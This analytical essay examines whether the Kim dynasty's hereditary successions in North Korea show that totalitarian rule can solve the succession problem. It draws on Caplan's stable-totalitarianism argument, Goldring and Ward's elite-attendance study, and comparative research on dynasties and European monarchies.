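# North Korea's Kim dynasty as evidence that totalitarian rule can last

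## The succession problem and the argument from North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since its founding in 1948. Kim Il Sung held power until he died in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until December 2011, and Kim Jong Il's son, Kim Jong Un, has ruled since. According to The Japan Times' *Still the same old North Korea* (2012), no communist state had passed from father to son before 1994.

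Besides specialists on Korea, a smaller group of writers studies the Kim family to learn whether a dictatorship could become permanent. They worry about stable totalitarianism, meaning totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or without end. The most brutal regimes of the twentieth century either lost a war or softened after their dictator died, which offers some comfort, but North Korea looks like an exception. How strong this evidence is depends on what "totalitarian" means and on an argument about dying dictators that the economist Bryan Caplan published in 2008.

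### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Totalitarianism is rule that tries to remake how people think and live. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan borrows a list of its five features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party that is headed by a leader and dominates the state, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy.

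Caplan derives all five from the aim of changing human nature. People do not want to change, so the party has to threaten them, and it makes the threats credible by carrying them out on a huge scale. The ideology has to crowd out rival beliefs. Control of the economy keeps resources from rival centres of power and leaves citizens dependent on the state for a living. In his view, most of the killing served to change the population, and only a small part served to keep the rulers in power.

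An authoritarian dictatorship demands obedience without trying to remake the whole of life. Caplan counts China after Mao as authoritarian. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he said that authoritarian government worries him far less than totalitarian government, because people have lived meaningful lives under it for most of history. He also thinks it lasts well, because many authoritarian governments provide a tolerable standard of living, so contact with richer countries does little to demoralise their officials. A long-lived monarchy or military regime is therefore little evidence that totalitarianism can last, and North Korea is relevant to the argument only if it is totalitarian.

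Political scientists now use "authoritarian" for every regime that is not an electoral democracy, as an interviewee explains in Statecraft's *How to Build an Authoritarian Regime*. Their findings about "authoritarian regimes" therefore cover both North Korea and much milder dictatorships. By Pipes's list, Grzelczyk (2012) uses "totalitarian" too broadly. *In the Name of the Father, Son, and Grandson* compares the Kims with "totalitarian successions" in Nicaragua, where the Somoza family's dictatorship had no real all-embracing ideology.

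The succession problem is the difficulty of replacing a dictator without a power struggle or a successor who abandons the system. Each danger can occur without the other, since a party can hand power smoothly to a man who then dismantles the system, and a fanatical supporter of the system can win a bloody struggle.

### Why the Soviet Union and China changed

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and Caplan asks whether something inherent in them cut them short or whether the world was lucky. Nazi Germany is the least informative case because it fell to foreign armies in under thirteen years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his own generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan therefore sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life, but nobody can know what would have happened after his death.

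The Soviet Union and China both had to replace their dictators. After Stalin died in 1953, several leading Communists fought for his position. Nikita Khrushchev won, kept the basic structure of the state, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues later removed him and ended public discussion of the party's past "mistakes", but they did not bring back mass murder. As the veterans of the Stalin years aged, the party had more trouble finding a reliable one to lead it, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms grew into much larger changes. The satellite states collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union followed in 1991. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief struggle Deng Xiaoping played down Maoist ideology, returned farming to private hands in all but name and moved gradually towards markets.

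Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the explanation that the two systems changed because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. On his account, the outcome depended on who became leader. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if his research programme on life extension had succeeded.

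This argument rests on very few cases. Caplan admits this, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as a single data point. For succession in particular he has only two cases, the Soviet Union and China, and the Chinese case is not clear-cut. A reader, Henri Hein, commenting on Econlib, the economics site where Caplan then blogged, pointed out that Mao lost prestige over the famine of the Great Leap Forward and had to change course in his own lifetime, under pressure from below. With so small a sample, one clear counterexample would matter a great deal, which is why people keep bringing up North Korea.

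### The dilemma and the hermit strategy

Caplan argued in 2008 that the new leaders lost heart because they could compare their countries with freer ones, which were visibly richer and happier. News of this leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime could largely solve the problem by cutting off contact with the outside world, which Caplan calls the hermit strategy. Future leaders would then grow up with less to compare their own country to.

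But isolation weakens a totalitarian state, because such states are bad at inventing things and need to borrow ideas from others. A closed state stagnates while its neighbours grow, until they can remove its rulers at little risk to themselves. So the regime must choose between openness, which corrupts its heirs, and isolation, which leaves it weak. Caplan expects isolation to work for "a few generations" and then fail.

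Caplan later changed his emphasis. Answering readers in 2021, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, he called growing knowledge of the West a minor influence on Soviet self-confidence compared with Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and his readmission of former prisoners to the party. Caplan does not apply this to North Korea, but if the fatal step is a successor disowning his predecessor, then sealing the border matters less than choosing an heir with strong reasons not to do so, such as a son whose claim to rule rests on his father's name.

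A world government would remove the dilemma altogether. With no outside world there would be nothing to compare and nobody to fall behind, and the state could stagnate in safety. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would come close to the same result. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan gave his "punchline": the technological danger is anything that helps to solve succession, and the political danger is movement towards world government. He had in mind brain scans that expose hidden sceptics in the party, drugs or genetic selection that make people docile, and longer lives for dictators. Better surveillance of the public worried him less, since the public was never the threat. (He gives artificial intelligence a footnote, where he doubts that a breakthrough would let one country subdue the rest.)

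Caplan ends with probability estimates that he admits are guesswork. He gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3% if parents stay free to make their own choices and 10% if governments regulate screening extensively.

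These figures do not fit the rest of the chapter very well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state is at most 20%. But a page earlier Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, so either the 5% is too low or "likely" is too strong.

Also, the estimate is about a government of the whole world, not about North Korea. Caplan thinks the danger almost disappears in the kind of future where a lone totalitarian state exists among many free ones.

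### What Caplan says about North Korea

Caplan mentions North Korea once in the sixteen-page chapter, as an example of a "hermit kingdom" alongside Communist Albania. He does not discuss the transfer of power from Kim Il Sung to Kim Jong Il, which had happened fourteen years before the book came out, or suggest that inheritance might solve the succession problem.

Caplan does not make the claim in his interviews and blog posts on the subject either. He told 80,000 Hours that when Kim Jong Il died, he went home and told his children that anything could be happening, including the murder of Kim Jong Un. He concluded that the new leader had things under control only after Kim executed his own uncle. These remarks suggest that Caplan did not think the family had solved the problem of succession. In *Durability vs. Stability*, a 2012 post on Bet On It, he called the dynasty durable but doubted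 that anyone could tell whether it was stable. In *The Great Successor*, a Bet On It review of Anna Fifield's biography of Kim Jong Un, he put the chance that Kim will rule for life at 90%, but added that at Kim's death the world would get to "throw the dice one more time".

When Caplan did discuss inheritance, he leaned toward the view that hereditary rule does not last. In early 2021 he was writing a series of Econlib posts on the forbidden political treatise in Orwell's *1984*. The treatise includes the claim that hereditary aristocracies have always been short-lived, while bodies that recruit their members, such as the Catholic Church, can last for hundreds or thousands of years. Caplan called this "brilliant".

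In a comment that Caplan reprinted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a reader signing as KevinDC argued that a dictator who fights his way to power destroys everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so only milder people remain when he dies. KevinDC suggested that a family dynasty might escape this pattern because the ruler can pick an equally brutal heir. Another reader, John Alcorn, objected that brutality and competence may not run in families, that children tend to fall back towards the average, and that one family is a very small pool of talent. He cited the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that inheritance reduces both competence and strife.

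Caplan replied that, of all forms of dictatorship, the hereditary kind selects least for bloodthirsty ambition. He granted that many hereditary rulers are awful tyrants, but argued that as a group they are the dictators most likely to give up power peacefully. The main worry, he said, is that weak heirs become figureheads for their advisers.

38 North's *Hereditary Succession in North Korea* (2012) presents a different version of the hereditary argument, in which the cult of the family secures the succession. Official doctrine held that the Kims were the best family in the country, so hardly anyone was likely to question Kim Il Sung's choice once he had endorsed his son. According to the article, Kim Il Sung "had solved" the instability that troubled other communist states after their founders died.

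KevinDC and 38 North address different questions. An heir whom everyone expects removes the occasion for a power struggle, but he may not keep the system once he inherits it. KevinDC's point is about the heir's character, so Alcorn's objection weakens it. The objection is much weaker against the argument from the family cult, which requires only an accepted heir. Pascal's remark about strife supports that argument.

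### The argument in five steps

No one writer sets out the whole argument from North Korea, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. North Korea is totalitarian and has stayed so.
2. Totalitarian regimes are weakest when the leader changes.
3. North Korea has changed leaders twice without liberalising.
4. Inheritance is a main reason for this.
5. So a regime can partly solve the succession problem without new technology.

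It is hard to dispute that North Korea began as a totalitarian state, but less clear whether it has remained one. In 2021 Caplan still described it, in Bet On It, as a combination of extreme hierarchy and extreme utopianism. But he had conceded in his 2008 chapter that totalitarian leaders drift over time from remaking human nature towards merely keeping control. A regime three generations old might retain all the machinery Pipes describes after its rulers have stopped trying to remake human nature.

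The evidence that totalitarian regimes are vulnerable when their leader dies comes mostly from the Soviet Union and China. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, lists failed succession plans as only one of three typical causes of collapse, along with war and resistance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin cited the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that dictatorships fairly often lose power before the leader dies, so even much longer lives for dictators would extend their regimes only moderately. Caplan replied that he does not see this pattern among the truly totalitarian regimes. Of those he had named, he could think of only one that lost power while its leader was alive, Pol Pot's Cambodia, which Vietnam invaded.

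The claim that North Korea went through both transfers of power "without liberalising" needs some care. In his review of Fifield, Caplan himself says that Kim Jong Un carried out a weaker version of Deng's economic reforms and greatly relaxed the state's hostility to consumer goods. Yet Caplan took Deng's reforms as part of the evidence that China had stopped being totalitarian. The difference between the two cases must therefore lie either in how far the reforms went or in the political controls that Kim left alone.

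The causal claim about inheritance is the easiest of the five to challenge. Even a sympathetic report from the human rights group HRNK, *The Last of the Paektu Bloodline* (2025), points to other factors. Its chapter on why hereditary dictatorship works in North Korea covers the army, the prospects for a coup or an uprising, and nuclear weapons. Isolation is another possible cause, and the one Caplan's chapter would suggest. Two handovers within one family, in one very closed country, are not enough by themselves to show which of these causes mattered.

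The conclusion is qualified with "partly" because there have been only two successful successions so far, while the fear is of rule that lasts for centuries. It also addresses only half of Caplan's dilemma. A dynasty that produced a loyal heir every time would still fall behind its neighbours, and Caplan expected the neighbours to win in the end because they could eventually remove the regime at little risk to themselves. But removing a regime that has nuclear weapons is risky, however poor the state becomes.

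## How the Kim family passed on power

North Korea changed leaders twice without giving up its system, as the third step of the argument requires. But the two transfers were very different. Kim Il Sung spent twenty years installing his son as his successor. Kim Jong Il seems to have put off arranging his succession until he had a stroke, and then had little more than three years to promote a son in his twenties.

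### Removing the rivals

The Soviet army occupied the north of Korea in 1945, and its officers backed Kim Il Sung as leader of the state they were building. He was 33 and had fought the Japanese as a guerrilla in Manchuria, then served in the Soviet army. Official North Korean history omits the Soviet role. The historian Benjamin Young notes in *Saving Socialism* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that propagandists credit the liberation of Korea to a revolutionary army under Kim that never existed.

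At first Kim shared power with Communists who had worked underground in Korea, others who had returned from China, and ethnic Koreans from the Soviet Union. He destroyed the underground group around the end of the Korean War. In February 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin's cult of personality. That August, members of the Chinese and Soviet groups challenged Kim at a meeting of the party's Central Committee but were defeated. Moscow and Beijing sent envoys who made him readmit his critics, but he purged both groups over the next few years. His old comrades from Manchuria took most of the top posts.

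After the Soviet collapse, according to Young, Kim Il Sung said that Gorbachev had ruined the Soviet Union but that the damage began under Khrushchev, whose speech attacking Stalin left the party without a centre. Kim said this decades after the speech, when it also served to justify his choice of heir, so it is imperfect evidence of what he thought in the 1950s. But the events of 1956 had given him good reason to fear a successor who would disown him.

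### Loyalty as a rule of life

In 1967, after another purge, the party adopted a "monolithic ideological system", which permitted only the leader's thought. In 1974 Kim Jong Il issued the Ten Principles to put this system into practice. They require people to treat the leader's authority as absolute, obey him unconditionally and measure everything they do against his teachings. North Koreans memorise the principles, and at regular meetings in workplaces and schools they confess their own lapses and criticise those of others.

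The tenth principle requires people to carry on the leader's cause from generation to generation, which made it easy to present support for his chosen heir as a duty to the leader himself. Kim Jong Il could also use the principles to accuse any official who crossed him of disloyalty to his father. A 2013 revision, under Kim Jong Un, came close to naming the family by requiring the party and the revolution to continue through the "Paektu bloodline". Mount Paektu is the supposed site of Kim Il Sung's guerrilla base and the official birthplace of Kim Jong Il.

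North Korea has no published rule for which relative inherits power. Kim Jong Il had to overtake his uncle Kim Yong Ju, a senior party official who had looked like the next in line, and his half-brother Kim Pyong Il, who then spent decades abroad as an ambassador. He did so partly by promoting his father's cult more zealously than anyone else. This matters for the dispute about whether a dictator's children will resemble him. Under a strict rule, the eldest son would inherit whatever he was like, whereas this contest favoured the relative who was most committed to the cult, or at least best at appearing so.

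### Twenty years of preparation

Kim Il Sung privately chose his son, Kim Jong Il, as his successor in February 1974, according to *Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession* by the political scientists Goldring and Ward (2023). Kim Jong Il ran the party's organisation department, which let him build a loyal following and read the party's internal intelligence. By the mid-1970s, East German diplomats had noticed that he was being groomed to succeed his father, according to Young, who also cites scattered evidence that the old guerrillas favoured him. Kim Il Sung made the choice public in 1980 and gave his son command of the army in 1991.

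Naming an heir early gives the heir a motive and an opportunity to seize power, but Goldring and Ward think the risk is usually small, since an heir who expects to receive the regime has good reason to protect it. Kim Jong Il waited to take over until his father died in July 1994. By then he was in his early fifties, and senior officials had been dealing with him as the next leader for years. He came to power soon after Soviet aid disappeared, with a famine approaching, and he kept the political system in place.

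The 1994 succession was a rather easy test of whether the regime could survive its leader's death, because Kim Jong Il already held much of the power when his father died. Stalin left no such heir, and Mao chose his, Hua Guofeng, only months before dying.

### The regime's claim to have solved succession

North Korean officials were boasting that they had solved the problem of succession long before the Soviet Union fell. In October 1980 the editor of the party newspaper, Rodong Sinmun, told a Soviet journalist that the founders of Marxism had been wrong not to deal with succession. A Polish diplomat reported from Pyongyang in 1982 that, according to the propaganda, only North Korea had resolved the issue properly. Young uses both reports to show how the party defended hereditary succession, which other communists regarded as feudal.

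The Soviet collapse gave the propagandists a much better argument. They held that the satellite states fell because they had imported their socialism from Moscow, and that the Soviet army failed to save the system because it lacked political conviction. They concluded that North Korea needed its own brand of socialism, an army at the centre of the revolution, and its own nuclear weapons, now that the Soviet Union could no longer protect it. Kim Jong Il wrote in 1995 that opportunists had destroyed socialism elsewhere by defaming the revolutionaries who came before them. He publicly mourned his father and promised to continue his work, which was meant to show that he was the opposite of Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

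The Soviet collapse cannot have caused the decision, because Kim Il Sung had chosen his son seventeen years earlier. Young calls the later argument an "opportunistic validation" of a path already taken. He does think that earlier struggles in Moscow and Beijing influenced the Kims. Pyongyang seems to have sped up the son's rise after Mao's widow and her allies, the Gang of Four, fell and Hua lost ground. In 1980 Kim Il Sung told the Chinese leadership that Hua's departure would damage China's stability. But Young concedes that no known document proves the connection. Mao was also still alive when Kim chose his son in February 1974, so the trouble after Mao's death can only have hastened an existing plan.

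China's leaders drew a similar lesson about Stalin without founding a dynasty. In a 2012 speech to party officials, Xi Jinping said dismissing Lenin and Stalin had confused people's thinking and undermined the Soviet party. A party can therefore try to protect its founders' reputations by disciplining its members, without relying on an heir's personal motive.

The regime relied on isolation as well as inheritance. In a 1999 article, state media called for a "mosquito net" to keep out foreign ideas, which is very close to what Caplan calls the hermit strategy. Isolation may be as important as hereditary succession in explaining why no North Korean Gorbachev has appeared.

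### The hurried transfer

Kim Jong Il had a major stroke in August 2008. Goldring and Ward report that specialists broadly agree the stroke shocked him into planning his succession. Until then, Kim Jong Un had held no office from which he could build a following. His eldest half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, had fallen from favour after Japanese police caught him entering Tokyo on a false passport in 2001. The family's former sushi chef wrote that the middle brother was never the heir.

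Preparation for Kim Jong Un's succession began in the armed forces, with a propaganda campaign in December 2008. Soldiers and security officers had to swear allegiance to him early in 2009, and later that year the heads of the security bodies began reporting to him. Several researchers believe that he ordered the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in March 2010 and the shelling of Yeonpyeong Island that November, partly to check that the military would obey him. He made his public debut between the two attacks, at a party conference in September 2010, fifteen months before his father died.

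Many outsiders expected Kim Jong Un to fail. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Asia, wrote in The New York Times that the regime could not hold together. In a report for the Wilson Center, Goldring and Ward call such expectations reasonable, because very few non-monarchies have managed two hereditary successions in a row.

Kim Jong Un removed the army chief, Ri Yong Ho, in July 2012. In December 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed, which many observers took as a sign that he was secure in power. In February 2017 attackers killed Kim Jong Nam at Kuala Lumpur airport with the nerve agent VX. South Korea and the United States blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

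Kim Jong Nam had no office and no known following inside the country, but as a son of Kim Jong Il he was a possible replacement under the doctrine of the bloodline. Inheritance limits how many people can plausibly claim power, but it also makes each of them a threat to whoever inherits it. North Korea avoided an open contest in 2011, but the succession was hardly peaceful in the years that followed.

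### What the guest lists show

Kim Jong Un was 27 and had little preparation when he took power. Goldring and Ward argue that he survived because his father had built him a base of support among officials from outside the inner circle. An heir needs experienced people to run the state, but the old ruler's closest associates are dangerous because they have the connections to control or remove him. Newly promoted officials are safer because they owe their positions to the succession and have had little time to build networks of their own.

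To test this, Goldring and Ward collected state news agency reports of all 1,573 public events that Kim Jong Il attended as leader between July 1994 and November 2011, from factory visits to missile tests. They identified 230 officials who accompanied him and analysed the 161 who appeared at least twice, sorting them by whether their main job was in the party, the military or the cabinet. Because Kim had governed under a "military first" policy before 2008, Goldring and Ward treated military officers as the inner circle and party officials as relative outsiders.

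The stroke is what makes the research design attractive. Normally a dictator decides when to prepare an heir partly because of how he is getting on with his officials, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. A stroke comes at a time that neither he nor they choose. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + ζ·Stroke + μ·Role + δ·(Stroke × Role) + controls

P is the probability that a given official attends a given event, Stroke is 0 before August 2008 and 1 afterwards, and Role marks the type of official. The important term, δ, measures whether attendance changed differently for that type of official after the stroke. The controls include age, sex and how long Kim had been in power.

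| Main job | Share of events attended before the stroke | Share after | Change in likelihood, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2.77% | 7.19% | +71% |
| Military | 6.59% | 5.61% | −29% (not significant) |
| Cabinet | 1.48% | 2.77% | +13% (not significant) |

Only the rise for party officials is statistically significant, and it is much smaller with the controls than in the raw figures, where their attendance more than doubles. Goldring and Ward also tried moving the cut-off to 2004, when Kim's personal power peaked by one estimate, and to the first nuclear test in October 2006. Party officials did not become more prominent after either date, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a general upward trend.

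The military result is harder to interpret. Goldring and Ward predicted no change because they reasoned that a visibly weak dictator would not dare to antagonise his generals. The estimated fall of 29% was not statistically significant, so it is consistent with their prediction, but it could also reflect a quiet demotion.

They then followed the party officials' careers up to Jang's execution. By their count, 18 of the 30 whose attendance had risen significantly played an important role under Kim Jong Un, compared with 7 of the 41 whose attendance had not. The 18 included people who supervised appointments, the army, propaganda and the secret police. Goldring adds in *The Kims Aren't Just Looking at Things* that promoting civilians kept the military from vetoing the young leader's policies or making him a puppet. Caplan's main worry about hereditary rule was such a figurehead, and Goldring's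 account suggests that a dictator can guard against it.

Six of the 30 people promoted fell from power, disappeared or died in suspicious circumstances while Kim Jong Il was still alive. In *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, a later book that covers both transfers, Goldring and Ward (2025) describe an heir who first governs through his new supporters while he pushes aside his father's inner circle, and later turns on some of the supporters too. Ri, a general, fell before Jang, a party man, which fits this order. In *Dynamics of the Inner Elite in Dictatorships*, Mahdavi and Ishiyama (2020) also found suggestive evidence of purges after December 2011 by mapping which officials appeared together on the leader's inspections.

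As I read the study's categories, its weakest part is more than a matter of taste because it affects the most important figures.

 

Goldring and Ward classify people by job, so they place Kim Jong Il's sister, Kim Kyong Hui, on the "outside" even though they acknowledge he relied on her before 2008. Her husband, Jang, lost his position in 2004 and was back at public events by 2006, but he had been a senior party official since the 1990s. That had given him plenty of time to make connections, so he was a poor example of a newcomer without a network. His connections may help explain why Kim Jong Un killed him.

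Reclassification would also not fix some limits of the evidence. State media decide which appearances to report, and powerful people in secretive jobs may rarely appear. Outsiders do not know Kim Jong Il's reasons. Goldring and Ward consider two other explanations, that he was pursuing policies that needed party officials or that he was protecting himself from a coup. They respond that party officials also appeared more often at military events, and that he reshuffled few generals. But Kim was sick, and he might still have relied more on his relatives and civilian staff for his own sake. Goldring and Ward acknowledge that their findings do not show that the strategy caused the regime to survive. A newer dataset from Song, Reidhead and Park (2025) tracks the ranks and posts of 505 officials, so researchers can now rely less on lists of who attended events.

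Goldring and Ward expect the method to work for any dictator with enough personal power over appointments, whether or not his successor is his son. They give the example of Cuba, where middle-aged technocrats rose alongside Raúl Castro's chosen successor, Miguel Díaz-Canel, who is not a relative. In North Korea, family descent may have determined the heir, but it did not put loyal people in charge of the army and the secret police.

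### Kim Ju Ae and a third transfer

Kim Jong Un is 42 and has announced no heir. Since late 2022 he has taken his daughter, reportedly named Kim Ju Ae and now about 13, to missile launches, parades and other major events. South Korea's National Intelligence Service concluded in April 2026 that she appeared to be next in line, based on her public activities and the protocol officials follow around her.

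The Associated Press interviewed 11 defectors for *Like gods reigning over humans* (2026), which NPR published. Eight of them thought Kim Jong Un's daughter was the heir, and the others doubted it because North Korean society is so patriarchal. Tae Yongho, a former diplomat, said that officials treat her as they once treated Kim Jong Un when he accompanied his father. A former army officer said her contacts in the country find it nonsensical to revere the girl as supreme leader. Kim Jong Un's sister is the only woman among the ruling party's 17 department directors. Defectors and analysts nonetheless expected people to accept another hereditary succession, at least in public. Eleven people who chose to leave are not a representative sample, and their contacts can tell them little about what senior officers would do.

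It is still unclear whether Kim has a son. In 2023 a South Korean lawmaker said the intelligence service had told a parliamentary committee that Kim's known daughter had an older brother, but the agency reportedly clarified that it was still checking. This was still the case in September 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026), and on 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026). The agency believes an older brother, if he exists, is in no position to succeed Kim. It also believes Kim has a younger child, whose sex it does not know.

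Some experts think elderly officials might refuse to take orders from a female leader, or that power would pass out of the Kim family if she married and left it to her children. Others say Kim Jong Un is too young to name an heir, since doing so could weaken his own authority. The regime's silence is weak evidence of whether he has chosen one, because Kim Il Sung kept his own choice private for six years.

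The next succession depends heavily on how long Kim Jong Un lives. South Korean intelligence describes him as extremely obese and at high risk of cardiovascular disease, but sees no other signs of poor health. If he lives another twenty years, his daughter could have as long an apprenticeship as Kim Jong Il had. If he dies soon, the heir may be a teenager who needs adults to govern for her, a situation the regime has never faced. Both previous leaders had chosen an heir and begun to give him power before they died.

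## Whether inheritance explains the regime's survival

Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il each left a son in power, and the regime outlived both fathers. But most dictatorships outlive a ruler who dies in office, with or without a son to succeed him. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that the same regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as a coup, a revolt or a term limit, only 43% of regimes lasted another year. Officials who have put up with a ruler until his death usually have privileges that a fight over the succession would endanger.

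Among highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army, 22% collapsed when the leader died. At that rate, a regime would have about a 61% chance of surviving two leaders' deaths (0.78 × 0.78). Even if inheritance made survival certain, it would make two successful handovers only about 1.6 times as likely, so North Korea's two handovers are weak evidence that inheritance explains the regime's survival.

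However, these figures count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same basic rules, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. They are therefore useful for judging the risk of a power struggle, but they do not measure Caplan's other worry, the risk that a successor gives up totalitarian rule.

### Why officials might accept a son

The standard theory of hereditary dictatorship comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1987 book *Autocracy*. In Kokkonen and Sundell's account of the theory in *Delivering Stability* (2014), an ageing dictator without an heir has trouble keeping his officials loyal, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after he dies. They begin to prepare for a struggle over the succession, and some may be tempted to strike first. Naming an heir gives them someone to unite behind, but the heir may not be willing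 to wait for the dictator to die.

Tullock suggests choosing an heir much younger than the ruler. An heir of 30 whose father is 60 can expect decades in power if he does nothing, so "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". A brother or a general of the ruler's own age has no such prospect. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) gives examples of relatives who did not wait. Rafael Trujillo's brother plotted against him in the Dominican Republic, and Hafez al-Assad's brother attempted a coup in Syria in 1983. A large age gap does not guarantee patience, however. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle, who was eighteen years older, in 1979.

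A son whose claim to rule rests on his father's name also has a reason to defend that name. In *Kim Jong Il and North Korea*, a study for the US Army War College, Scobell (2006) observed that North Korea had never had a "de-Kimification" to match Khrushchev's attack on Stalin or China's reassessment of Mao, and he thought one extremely unlikely while Kim Il Sung's son was in charge. Of the arguments for inheritance, this one bears most directly on Caplan's problem. But a loyal son could change the system while praising the man who built it. Chiang Ching-kuo inherited Taiwan's dictatorship from his father, Chiang Kai-shek, in the 1970s and lifted martial law in 1987.

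Brownlee tested whether officials prefer a ruler's son to a power struggle. He examined 258 rulers since the Second World War who were not monarchs and had held power for at least three years, and found 22 who could have handed power to a son. The outcome depended largely on whether the ruler or the ruling party came first. Where the ruler came first, five of seven groomed their sons, and all five sons took office. Where the party came first, only three of fifteen rulers managed to install a son. The rule that sons inherit only where the ruler came first fits 17 of the 22 cases, or 77%. With so few cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

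Brownlee's explanation is that an established party already has a way of choosing leaders, while officials without such a party settle for the ruler's son. North Korea seems to fit. Song and Wright (2018), in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, point out that the country's party and army were new and divided into factions, and that Kim Il Sung had helped create them under Soviet occupation. Neither had ever picked a leader without him.

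This helps to explain why officials accepted Kim Jong Il, but it does not show whether accepting him saved the regime. Brownlee studied who took office, and Kokkonen and Sundell note that his evidence does not show whether succession arrangements make regimes more stable. Brownlee left out Haiti because François Duvalier's choice of such a young son was exceptional, and he notes that including it would have strengthened his result. But the son later lost power, so Haiti counts against the argument that inheritance explains the North Korean regime's survival.

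### Evidence from European monarchies

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's theory on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared three rules of succession: primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits; agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's brothers come before his sons; and election, under which nobles chose the ruler, usually from within the royal family. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

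| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Depositions might have become rarer over the centuries for other reasons, so Kokkonen and Sundell used a survival model. In simplified form:

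h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁·Primogeniture + β₂·Seniority + controls)

Here h(t) is the risk that a monarch who has kept the throne for t years loses it at that point, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk. exp(β₁) is the risk under primogeniture divided by the risk under election. It is 0.25, a 75% lower risk, with controls only for the time trend, and 0.37 with controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Comparing different periods within the same country gives 0.34.

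Kings who could impose primogeniture may already have been secure. The comparison within countries reduces this problem, but a king could still have introduced the rule just as his power was growing. Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. They are rightly cautious about this result, because a deposed king is less able to pass the throne to his son.

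The bigger difficulty is that North Korea does not practise primogeniture, so no fixed rule identifies the heir in advance. The leader picks a relative and may keep the choice to himself for years. Kokkonen and Sundell classify this kind of selection with election, and they warn that rulers who can choose their heirs tend to delay or change their minds. Kim Jong Il delayed until his stroke. North Korea has still had the patient heirs Tullock describes, since the age gaps of about 30 years between the first two leaders and about 40 between the second and third are even larger than those under primogeniture.

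Deposing a king also usually meant getting another king, so these results concern the safety of rulers more than the survival of political systems. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that primogeniture went with longer dynasties and fewer civil wars at successions in 27 monarchies. But Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture initially raised the risk of removal by foreign enemies, and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. They suggest that choosing rulers by birth order produced some poor war leaders.

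### Dynasties that fell and parties that lasted

Jean-Claude Duvalier succeeded his father in Haiti in 1971 and fled in 1986 after an uprising. Bashar al-Assad inherited power in Syria in 2000 and fled in December 2024, after protests that began in 2011 turned into a long war. His flight ended what Al Majalla's *From Bashar al-Assad to Mojtaba Khamenei* describes as more than half a century of family rule. Neither state was totalitarian by Pipes's list, so neither shows that a totalitarian dynasty must fall. But both sons lost power years after inheriting it, under pressure from people outside the inner circle, and having an accepted heir gives a regime no protection against that pressure.

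A column in Scoop, a New Zealand news site, argues that family rulers do better when they combine the family's fortunes with a party and a strong bureaucracy. The columnist concedes that such regimes, including the Assads', have still proved vulnerable to overthrow.

After an American and Israeli strike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, the Assembly of Experts named his son Mojtaba as his successor within days. This fits the idea that a frightened inner circle unites behind a son, but it fits less well with Brownlee's finding about institutions, since the Assembly had chosen a leader before.

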